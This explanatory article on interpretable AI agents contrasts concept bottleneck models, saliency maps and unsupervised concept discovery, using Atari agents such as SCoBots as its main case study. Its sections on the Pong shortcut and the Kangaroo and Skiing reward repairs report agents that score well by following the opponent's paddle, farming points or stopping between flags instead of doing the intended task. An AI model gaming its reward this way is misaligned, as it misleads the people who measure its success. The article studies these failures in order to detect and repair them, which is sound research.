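# Inspectable AI agents: concepts defined by humans versus concepts discovered without supervision

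## What a concept, a bottleneck and an inspectable step are

An inspectable AI agent is a system whose decisions a person can follow, step by step, from what the system observes to what it does. Agents built on neural networks are mostly not inspectable, because they turn an image into an action through millions of unlabelled arithmetic operations. Researchers have two main ways of making the steps in between readable. One is to make every decision depend only on a short list of quantities that people named in advance, such as the distance from a paddle to a ball, though the list may leave out something the task needs. The other is to let the network form its own internal quantities during training and then look for ones that a person recognises, though these quantities may not match any human idea.

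### An agent and its unreadable numbers

An agent repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Karpathy (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the Atari game Pong as a running example. The agent controls one of two paddles. At each moment it receives an image of the screen, 210 by 160 pixels in three colours, and moves its paddle up or down. It wins a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when it misses the ball. Such agents usually learn through reinforcement learning, which in its simplest form starts with a random policy and lets it play. Training makes moves that came before a won point slightly more likely and moves that came before a lost point slightly less likely. After thousands of games, the policy plays well.

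Such a policy can be small. The network in that example shrinks the screen to 80 by 80 pixels, subtracts the previous frame so that movement shows up, and feeds the resulting 6,400 numbers to 200 artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. One last weighted sum turns the 200 outputs into a probability of moving up. The network has about 1.28 million weights. Anyone can print them, but none corresponds to the ball or to a paddle. Drawn as pictures, the weights of several neurons show alternating bright and dark spots along a path that the ball can take. Such a neuron responds to the ball at several separate places but not in between, so its output alone does not show where the ball is.

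Larger networks have the same problem. Thompson, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, describe deep learning models as producing their outputs through transformations spread across many neurons. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi–Henry, Fel and Franchi, 2025) recounts that early attempts to pair single neurons with single concepts ran into trouble because later studies found that one neuron often responds to several different things. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. That move may have been hasty, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the neurons of language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do.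 Neurons may be better units of analysis than researchers had thought, but someone still has to work out what each one responds to.

A concept is a unit of meaning that a model represents, such as "striped chest" or "distance from paddle to ball". It is human-aligned when its value in the model varies with the corresponding human concept in the world.

### The bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Let x be an input of d numbers (the pixels of a photograph, say) and y the answer the model should give. People choose k concepts, and every training example carries the correct concept values c along with the correct answer. The model then has two parts:

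- an encoder g, which maps the d input numbers to k concept values, ĉ = g(x);
- a predictor f, which maps those k values to an answer, ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)).

The predictor receives only the k concept values, not x itself, and this restriction is the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to k neurons, and add a training penalty for any difference between a neuron's value and the labelled value of its concept. Designers can train the two parts together by minimising the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ sets how much the concept labels count. When λ is close to zero, the result is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. Designers can also train g on the concept labels alone and then train f, using either g's predictions or the true concept labels as inputs.

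Suppose a model must tell two invented bird species apart using two concepts. Species A has a striped chest and species B has a white throat. The encoder scores each concept from 0 to 1, and the predictor computes 2 × (striped chest) − 3 × (white throat). It answers A if the result is above zero and B otherwise. If the encoder gives a photograph 0.9 for "striped chest" and 0.8 for "white throat", the result is 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6, so the model answers B.

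A birdwatcher looking at the same photograph sees that the pale patch on the throat is glare from the sun, so she sets "white throat" to 0 by hand. The score becomes 1.8 and the answer changes to A, with no retraining. Changing a concept's value by hand and letting the model recompute its output is called an intervention. This one corrects the mistake and also explains it, because she now knows that the model would have answered A if it had not registered a white throat. Setting "striped chest" to 0 in the original case leaves the answer at B, so that concept did not cause the error.

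Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) survey more than a hundred works on these models in *What's in the Bottle?* and add that the split helps to locate faults. Here the encoder was wrong and the predictor worked correctly. If both concept values had been right and the answer still wrong, the fault would be in the predictor f.

This picture depends on two conditions. First, the concepts must contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the answer. Knab and colleagues write this as y ⊥ x | c, meaning that once the concepts c are known, the input x adds no information about the answer y. If the two species differed only in the colour of their legs, the toy model could not tell them apart, however good its encoder was. Second, the predicted concepts must track the real ones. If the number labelled "white throat" actually tracked the brightness of the whole photograph, setting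 it to 0 would not correct the model's judgement about the throat. Koh and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on the concepts, measured on examples the model did not train on, as an estimate of whether interventions will be meaningful.

An intervention changes a concept's value inside the model, and a concept that affects the model's answer need not cause the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a knee that swells because of arthritis. Making a healthy knee swell would not give the patient arthritis, but correcting a model's value for "swelling" can still improve its estimate of how severe the arthritis is.

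For an agent, x is what it observes and y is its action, so the policy has the form f(g(x)). Each concept value is an inspectable step, meaning an intermediate result that a person can read and check. A policy may have several such steps in a row. For example, a Pong policy could use pixels to compute the positions of the ball and paddles, use those positions to compute distances, and use the distances to choose "up" or "down".

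### Explaining afterwards, naming in advance, discovering

The bottleneck has to be there from the start of training, or at least someone has to build it in, whereas a post-hoc explanation takes a finished model as it is. For agents that play from images, the most common post-hoc explanation has been the importance map (also called a saliency map), a picture of the screen that highlights the regions that influenced the decision.

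Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make one as follows. They take a frame I and blur a small patch around one point, which gives a nearly identical frame I′ in which the exact contents of that patch are uncertain. They run the policy on both and compare the scores it assigns to the possible actions, before these become probabilities. The importance of the point is

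S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

half the squared distance between the two lists of scores. Repeating this every five pixels gives the whole map. Blurring has an advantage over painting the patch grey, since a grey square introduces edges and colours of its own. An older family of methods computes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. That is cheap and mathematically clear, but the change it describes usually leads to an image that could never occur in the game, which makes the maps hard to interpret.

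The maps can correct an impression formed by watching an agent play. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But the map showed that, while the ball approached, blurring the agent's own paddle changed the policy, and blurring almost anything else, including the ball, did not. They inferred that the agent was running through a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent always behaved the same way.

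That inference goes beyond the map, though. A map shows where the sensitive pixels are, but the same spot lights up whether the policy uses the ball's position, its speed or its mere presence. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents that researchers in 11 papers had supported with importance maps, and found further experimental evidence for 3. They also tested a well-known claim about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the maps light up around it, suggesting that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the tunnel should move the bright region too. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall so that the tunnel appeared on the other side, and the pattern did not follow. They recommend treating the maps as a source of hypotheses, which seems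 about right, because the blur measures something real about the policy but the claim about "aiming" is a guess until someone tests it.

Post-hoc analysis, done after a network is trained, can also use concepts. A researcher may train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict "white throat" from the network's activations. However, the network may never have formed that concept. Koh and colleagues note that even when the probe succeeds, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only this concept changes, which makes it hard to check whether the concept affects the answer.

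Rocchi–Henry and colleagues call the bottleneck approach interpretability "by design" and contrast it with interpretability "by discovery", in which nobody specifies the concepts in advance. An algorithm such as a sparse autoencoder searches the activations for recurring patterns, and people then look at the inputs that activate each pattern and try to name it. Discovery can also happen during training, when a network has a bottleneck but no concept labels. In both cases, people name the patterns only after they are found, so nobody has to label examples in advance, but there may be no name that fits.

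### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning that led the model to its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A system that learns to imitate human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive reason that played no part in the prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge will act on the reason.

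Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful, and showing that people perform better with it cannot either. As a counterexample to the second test, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

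Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that are supposed to be readable from the start, treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify. A concept bottleneck meets part of this standard by construction. Its predictor receives only the k concept values, so a report that the answer depended on them is true. But the architecture does not guarantee that the number called "white throat" measures white throats. Rocchi–Henry and colleagues call bottleneck concepts plausible by construction, because people chose them, but not necessarily faithful to the factors that organise the data. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

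### From attributes to agents

Concept bottlenecks were used before they had that name, originally to recognise unfamiliar kinds of object rather than to explain decisions. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training pictures. They described 50 kinds of animal by 85 attributes, such as shape and colour. A system that has learned the attributes from some animals can then recognise a new one from its description alone.

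In the same year, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, used named attributes to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for traits such as "bangs" or "round jaw" and passed the scores to a final classifier, which cut the best previous error rate on a standard test by about 24%. Many cues to a person's identity have no concise description, so they also built "simile" classifiers, which score how closely a mouth or a nose resembles that of a particular reference person. The simile classifiers needed no attribute labels and cut the error rate by about 26%, and the two kinds together cut it by about 32%. In this early result on a single benchmark, named and unnamed cues complemented each other.

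Neural networks trained straight from input to answer soon became more accurate than these systems, and the idea that readable concepts reduce performance became common. Koh and colleagues tested this idea again with modern networks. On photographs of 200 bird species, their jointly trained bottleneck of 112 attributes had an error rate of 19.9%, against 17.5% for a standard network. On grading arthritis in knee x-rays, a bottleneck of 10 clinical concepts did slightly better than the standard network. Interest grew quickly after that. Of the works Knab and colleagues survey, 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

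Most of this research is on image classification. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied the idea to Atari agents and used it to find a fault in Pong agents that importance maps had not revealed. They state as an underlying assumption of their design that its processing steps "should be inspectable and understandable by a human user". They contrast this with bottlenecks learned without supervision, where "there is no guarantee" that the concepts will be human-aligned, although they may be.

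## Why people want to see an agent's steps

Requiring readable steps, as Delfosse and colleagues do in their design, rules out most of the networks an engineer would otherwise use, so the requirement needs a justification. A score shows how well an agent does a task, but not how it does so. People want to see the steps so that they can catch an agent that does well for the wrong reason, repair the step at fault, hold someone responsible for a decision, or learn something about the task. These aims have different requirements. For instance, learning from an agent only requires reading its steps, while repairing it requires being able to change them.

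### A good score for the wrong reason

Training rewards an agent for its actions, regardless of why it took them. If two features of a game always occur together, a policy that follows either one earns the same reward, so the score does not show which one the agent uses. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right action in training but that the designers did not mean the agent to use. Relying on a shortcut does no harm until it and the intended feature stop occurring together.

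Delfosse and colleagues found a shortcut in Pong. They trained two kinds of agent to play the game. The deep agents used an ordinary neural network to turn screen images into actions. The readable agents started with a list of the objects on the screen and computed named relations between them, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles. They then chose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that each compare one quantity with a threshold.

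A game of Pong runs to 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. The readable agents averaged 17.2 and the deep agents 16.4, while the reference score for a human player is 14.6. An agent that presses buttons at random gets −20.7.

Importance maps of the deep agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, the three things that move in Pong. A human player would watch them too, so the maps gave no cause for concern.

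The readable agent's tree showed that, in the game state the researchers examined, the agent moved up because of the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's. The researchers concluded that the agent was largely ignoring the ball. They then looked more closely at the opponent and found that the game's program makes it follow the ball's height with a small delay.

To measure how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball, the researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the paddle and the ball every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which equals 1 when two quantities lie on a rising straight line, was 0.996. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order, was 0.995. An agent that keeps level with the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always level with the ball. The paddle may even be the better guide, because the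 ball flickers on the screen.

The researchers then hid the opponent from the agents. The opponent kept returning the ball as before, so an agent that followed the ball should have coped. But both the deep agents and the readable agents fell to the level of random play.

### What the tree and the test each contributed

The tree alone did not establish that the agent "largely" ignored the ball. The fragment of it on a poster by Delfosse and colleagues also contains several questions about the vertical distance to the ball, so the researchers had to judge how the questions combine. A less suspicious reader could have concluded from the same fragment that the agent was watching the ball. The result with the hidden opponent makes the researchers' reading convincing.

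The link is even weaker for the deep agents. Nobody read their steps, and the tree belonged to a different agent. The finding carried over because it was about the game. In Pong, the opponent's height can stand in for the ball's, and any agent trained on the game could exploit that. The test then showed that the deep agents could not play without seeing the opponent, but it did not show that they compute anything like a distance between paddles.

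Hiding the opponent also produces a screen with one paddle, which the agents never saw in training, and a network can fail on unfamiliar images for many reasons. In a second modified game, which mostly avoids this problem, the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This change makes the game no harder for a person. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried this version on deep agents trained with several standard methods. The typical score fell from 19 to −15 for agents trained with DQN and from 18 to −15 for those trained with PPO. Since both paddles were still on the screen, the shortcut is the most likely explanation.

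Scores fell only from 9 to 6 for agents trained with a third method, IMPALA, and a more complex network. These agents were weaker players to begin with, but their results show that not every agent trained on Pong learns this shortcut.

The Pong case is strong evidence about these agents in this game, but we can infer little from it about how often readable steps reveal a fault, because it is a single discovery by the people who built the readable agent and knew it well.

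### Repairing the step at fault

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the readable agent by removing the opponent from the list of objects it could use. Agents trained this way averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play when the opponent was hidden. So an agent can play Pong well without seeing its opponent, apparently by returning steep shots that the opponent struggles to catch.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of removing the opponent, because the researchers also removed colours and several other quantities they considered irrelevant. But none of those other removals would obviously have made an agent watch the ball.

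The researchers made this repair by changing the design and training again, not by altering a finished agent. The advantage is precision, because they could delete one named object and be certain that the new policy did not use it. A deep agent has no entry called "opponent" to delete, but engineers who know about the fault could blank out the opponent in the training images or change the reward. Delfosse and colleagues changed the reward for a readable agent, adding a bonus for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height, and report that it also learned to play without relying on the opponent.

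Sometimes an agent's steps make sense but its goal is wrong. In the game Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. But punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing. The unrepaired readable agents scored about 91 without completing the level, on a scale where random play is 0 and the human reference score is 100. The tree showed an agent punching when a monkey was close, which is a sensible way to collect points.

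The researchers left that step alone and changed the reward. They used a few lines of code to reward the agents for going up and for moving towards the joey, which meant left on some floors and right on others. With this reward, the agents completed the level.

Anyone watching the unrepaired agent could have seen that it never reached the joey, so the researchers did not need to read its steps to diagnose the problem. The named concepts were more useful for the repair, because the researchers could write the new reward directly in terms of the kangaroo's position and movement.

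A repair can also go wrong. In Skiing, where the player should pass between pairs of flags, the researchers first added a reward based only on the distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, and continued down the slope only after they added a reward for speed. Named concepts made both versions easy to write, but they did not show in advance that the first one would fail.

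### Holding someone responsible

When an agent causes harm, someone has to work out who is responsible. Readable steps help to locate the fault, as in the bird example, and so help to identify the people behind it. If a Pong agent misses because it had the ball in the wrong place, whoever supplied the object detector may be responsible. If the positions were right and the agent followed the opponent anyway, the people who trained and approved the policy may be responsible. In Kangaroo, it would be whoever chose the points as the reward. An investigator who has only a deep agent's screen images and actions cannot easily separate these cases. Even a full record of the steps shows only what went wrong, and who is liable for it depends on laws and contracts.

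The European Union's AI Act makes part of this aim a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

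Neither article requires readable internal steps. Article 13 calls for an "appropriate type and degree of transparency". The instructions must describe a system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could plausibly argue that good documentation and a post-hoc explanation are enough. The Act therefore gives designers a reason to make systems easier to oversee, but it does not favour named concepts over discovered ones, or either over post-hoc explanations.

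### Learning from the agent

An agent may also have learned something about its task that people had not noticed. Readers of the Pong tree made two small discoveries about the game itself. They first learned something about how the opponent moves, and then learned from the repaired agent that a player can manage without seeing the opponent.

Readable rules can also be short enough for a person to try. In one state of Skiing, the readable agent steered right because the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels to the right of the skier. A beginner could use that rule right away, or see why it would fail in another position.

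Misreadings matter less to people who want to learn about the task than to people who want to repair the agent. Delfosse and colleagues used a random agent to measure the correlation between the opponent and the ball, so their result would hold even if they had misread the tree. An engineer who misreads a tree may delete the wrong concept and leave the fault in place.

### Whether tests could replace inspection

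Hiding the opponent exposed the deep agents' weakness without anyone reading their steps. This suggests that people could instead rely on behavioural tests, which change the agent's surroundings and record what it does.

In a well-known case from the platform game CoinRun, testing was enough to reveal an agent's shortcut, and the experimenters did not need a readable agent. The agent is supposed to reach a coin, which in training always lies at the end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues recount that when di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the trained agents avoided it and headed for the end of the level. Behavioural tests work on agents of any design, and they measure what the agent does, which is what matters most in use. The poster by Delfosse and colleagues goes too far in describing the shortcuts of deep agents as "undetectable", since their own experiment detected one.

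Blüml and colleagues, some of whom work in the same Darmstadt laboratory, put much more weight on tests. They argue that when an agent's policy is a neural network people can't read, changing the environment is the only way to show explicitly that the agent relies on a shortcut.

Defenders of inspection can reply that a tester must first know which test to run. In CoinRun, the coincidence is easy to spot because anyone who knows how the levels are built knows that the coin is always at the end. The coincidence in Pong is less obvious, and hiding the opponent is an odd thing to try without a reason. *HackAtari* (2024) points out that the standard Atari games offer no variations to test for such faults. Researchers have to build the modified games themselves, and because the original source code is not public, they do so by overwriting values in the game's memory as it runs.

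The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of features. A game with ten features that a tester can either change or leave alone can be modified in 1,023 ways.

This reply is weaker than it used to be because there are now more ready-made tests. *HackAtari* introduced 50 variations of 16 games, and a year later Blüml and colleagues counted more than 224 variations across more than 33 games. A developer can run an agent through the whole collection without first guessing what is wrong with it. When Blüml and colleagues tested agents on part of the collection, readable agents lost points too, though generally fewer than deep agents.

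Still, a collection of modified games covers only the changes that someone thought of making. Blüml and colleagues warn that as their collection becomes popular, agents may become fitted to its particular changes, making it less useful for finding faults. An agent's score may also fall either because it relied on a shortcut or because the modified game is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore concentrate on changes that people can handle without losing points. This makes a shortcut a much more likely cause of the drop, but it does not identify which shortcut the agent used.

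Testing seems indispensable because neither the tree nor the importance maps could have established what the Pong agents depended on. Inspection is useful because it shortens the search. The tree gave the researchers a reason to hide the opponent before trying hundreds of other changes, and once the agents had failed, the researchers could also see from it what to remove.

### Readable steps and false confidence

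Another objection is that readable steps may lead people to trust an agent when they should not. Blüml and colleagues say the importance maps had this effect in Pong, making viewers think that the agent attended to all the relevant objects when it was using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height.

A decision tree is more specific than a map, but it can also mislead. Before the repair, the readable agents had the same shortcut as the deep agents and failed just as badly when the opponent disappeared. Their design made the fault easier to find but did not prevent it. A manager who approved one of them because it was "interpretable", when nobody had studied its tree, would have approved an agent that could not play without seeing its opponent.

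People who do study the tree may still miss the fault. One path through it explains one decision in one state, and a shortcut may be in a branch nobody has looked at. Delfosse and colleagues note that irrelevant concepts make a tree harder to inspect, and an agent may have many of them before pruning.

The labels on the steps may also be wrong. In the Pong experiments, the objects' positions came from the game's memory with almost no error, so the label "distance to the ball" was correct. An agent that has to find the ball in an image can put it in the wrong place, and the reader will see the same label. Article 14 requires overseers to stay aware of over-reliance, but they can be aware of the risk and still not know which label to doubt.

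The objection applies to reading the steps without testing them. People can test whether a readable step is accurate. If the step shows the agent following the opponent's paddle, hiding the paddle should ruin its play, and if it still plays well, the reading was wrong. The importance maps didn't support such a prediction, because they could look the same whether the agent followed the ball or the opponent.

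## The case for concepts named in advance

Hiding the opponent's paddle in Pong was an informative test because the suspicious step was a distance to that paddle, and anyone can point to both ends of that distance on the screen. People who favour named concepts want every step of an agent's decision to be this easy to interpret. They argue that if a person must check a decision, the system should compute it from quantities the person already understands. The person can then compare each value with the situation without first working out what the value stands for.

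### Readable models instead of explained ones

The best-known argument for this position is about models used in courts and hospitals, and comes from Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. When a model is too complicated to understand, or its owners keep it secret, developers often fit a second, simpler model that imitates it and present the imitation as an explanation. Rudin objects that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, since if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. An imitation that is right 90% of the time gives a wrong account in one case out of ten, and a reader can't tell which cases those are.

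A model fitted to imitate another model may predict its outputs well but rely on different factors. COMPAS is a secret scoring tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can reproduce scores computed without it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

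Rudin proposes using a model short enough to understand without a second model that imitates it. In one example, an algorithm found three rules in data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Everyone else is predicted not to be arrested. The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. A defendant can check the three rules by hand.

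Many people assume that such simplicity costs accuracy. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data that already consist of meaningful features, and describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more, because the team could then find and correct faults in the data. Rudin does concede that readable models take more work. Someone has to search for a model that minimises

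(fraction of cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model),

where λ sets how much error people will accept for a shorter model. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. This search is hard in general, and experts must also decide what counts as readable in their field.

Rudin's argument is convincing for bail decisions, but it doesn't transfer directly to an agent that plays from images, because people can't read pixels the way they can read a defendant's age or prior offences. Rudin also counts as readable some models that compare a new case with examples, and these need not use any concept that people named. So the argument supports using models that people can read rather than models that are explained afterwards, but it doesn't settle where the concepts should come from.

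### Named concepts for images

In Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck, an encoder network first estimates the readable quantities from the pixels, and a predictor then works from those estimates. They tested it on 36,369 examples from a study of knee arthritis, in which radiologists had graded the severity of the disease and ten visible signs of it, and on 11,788 photographs of birds. They compared three ways of training the bottleneck. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concept values; in sequential training, it learns from the encoder's estimates; and in joint training, the two parts learn together.

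| Training | Error in knee grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The knee errors are root mean squares, and lower is better in both columns. The bottleneck did not increase error on the knees, probably because radiologists grade arthritis from these same signs. On the birds, it raised error by about two percentage points with joint training and by more than six without it. The joint model may have recovered accuracy because its concept values carried extra information about the species, which would make them less trustworthy as concepts.

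Named concepts also saved data on the knees, where a sequentially trained bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the examples to match the standard network. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case in which all the relationships are linear and the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. With d input numbers, k concepts, noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the answer, and a large training set, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck divided by that of a standard model is at most

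((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, the ratio is at most 0.11/1.1, or one tenth. The bottleneck helps most when the input is large, the answer is noisy, and the concepts are few and cleanly measured. The formula assumes that the right concepts are on the list.

Koh and colleagues tested whether people could train an ordinary network and find the concepts afterwards. Linear probes on the standard networks got the bird attributes wrong 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. On the knee task, the probes' average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck. This is fairly direct evidence for naming concepts in advance when people know which ones they want, though it covers only two tasks and the simplest kind of probe.

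The bottleneck also let experts influence the decision by correcting the model's concept values. When the researchers replaced two of the ten knee concepts with the radiologists' values, the error in the grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did best when they replaced all ten, because its predictor had learned from true values. But corrections slightly increased the error of a jointly trained model that gave the concept labels very little weight. Developers therefore have to choose between the best accuracy without correction and the best response to correction.

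The corrections in these tests came from the data sets' own labels, with no radiologist or birdwatcher taking part. For the birds, Koh and colleagues had used a majority vote to give every member of a species the same attributes, which is why they describe the bird results as optimistic.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether networks use the background as a shortcut for identifying birds. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 63% of the birds and the jointly trained bottleneck 48%. Several species share an attribute such as black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training and the encoder was less likely to associate the two. The bottleneck's error rate is still high, and Koh and colleagues do not expect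 an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection.

### From a screen to an action

Delfosse and colleagues call their readable Atari players Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. Most concept bottlenecks describe single objects, such as the wing colour of a bird. An agent usually needs relations between objects as well, since a ball's position means little in Pong until one knows where the paddle is. SCoBots therefore have more than one bottleneck, and the policy is a chain:

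s → Ω → Γ → a.

Here, s is the last few frames of the game. An object extractor turns them into Ω, a list of objects with properties such as class, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation. A relation extractor then applies a fixed set of functions to the objects to produce Γ, the relational concepts. The functions include distance along each axis, straight-line distance, speed, velocity and the point where one object will cross another's path. An action selector uses Γ to choose the action a.

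The relations differ from Koh and colleagues' concepts in how they get their meaning. A bird model learns "black wings" from labelled examples and may learn it imperfectly. A SCoBot's "horizontal distance" is a subtraction that a person wrote. Training cannot change it, and it is correct whenever the positions are correct.

The action selector begins as a small neural network with two layers of 64 neurons, because networks are easy to train by reinforcement learning. The researchers then convert it into a decision tree with VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed for this purpose. VIPER works as follows:

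1. The trained network plays, and VIPER records each situation together with the action the network chose.
2. VIPER fits a decision tree to these records.
3. The tree plays. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided, so VIPER looks up what the network would do there and adds the answers to the records.
4. VIPER fits a new tree, with extra weight on situations where a wrong action would be costly, and repeats the last two steps many times. It keeps the best tree.

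The weight of a situation s is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the future reward the network would collect from there and the second term is the reward if it first took the worst available action. In Pong, the weight is small when the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle. With this weighting, Bastani and colleagues got a tree with 769 nodes that won every point. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to do the same.

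The finished tree plays the game without the network. Because the tree is itself the policy, Rudin's objection to imitations does not apply.

One decision in Skiing shows how the stages fit together. The object extractor lists the skier and the two nearest flags. Suppose it puts the skier at x = 60 and the left-hand flag at x = 82. The relation extractor then calculates a horizontal distance of +22. On the path that Delfosse and colleagues show, the tree chooses "right" because this distance is greater than 15. A person can check every stage against the screen. She can see whether the flag is where the extractor put it, and steering right makes sense because a skier to the left of the left-hand flag is outside the gate. If the extractor had placed the flag ten pixels too far to the left, the distance would have been 12 and the tree would have followed another branch. By comparing the flag's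 recorded position with the screen, she would trace the error to the object extractor.

Researchers can also check a tree's behavior with a theorem-proving program. Bastani and colleagues used one to test whether a 31-node tree could ever lose a simplified version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The program found a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth, and the ball may get past. The researchers added one node at the top of the tree to handle such cases, and the program then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds. The original network did not fail in the case the program found, so VIPER had introduced the fault, but the researchers had no way to find out whether the network had other faults.

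### How well the agents play

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and ordinary deep agents on nine Atari games, three times each from different random starts, with 20 million frames per run. For the guided SCoBots in the table, experts also removed some concepts and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Deep agents | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
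| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The unguided column is the fairer test of how much the bottleneck hurts performance, and the effect there looks close to zero. Unguided SCoBots scored higher than the deep agents in seven games, tied in Skiing and scored slightly lower in Freeway. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents in every game. That overstates the results for guided SCoBots, which scored well below the deep agents in Boxing.

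The deep agents also had a harder task, because they had to learn to interpret raw images, while the SCoBots received nearly perfect object positions from the start. The same deep method scored higher with an older configuration of the games, which differs in how it repeats button presses and limits the size of rewards. It reached 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix after the same amount of training. Delfosse and colleagues report no SCoBots results for that configuration. The table does show that a policy forced to rely on named concepts can play these games competently, which many people would have doubted, but it doesn't show whether such a policy can keep up with the best deep agents.

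To test how much the agents depend on perfect positions, the researchers made the object extractor miss each object 5% of the time and misplace the rest by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels along each axis. The agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. However, these agents still used neural networks to choose actions. The researchers did not report the same test for the trees, and a tree with a sharp threshold at 15 pixels could well be more sensitive to a 3-pixel error. Real extractors can also make systematic mistakes, such as confusing two similar objects, which random noise does not reproduce.

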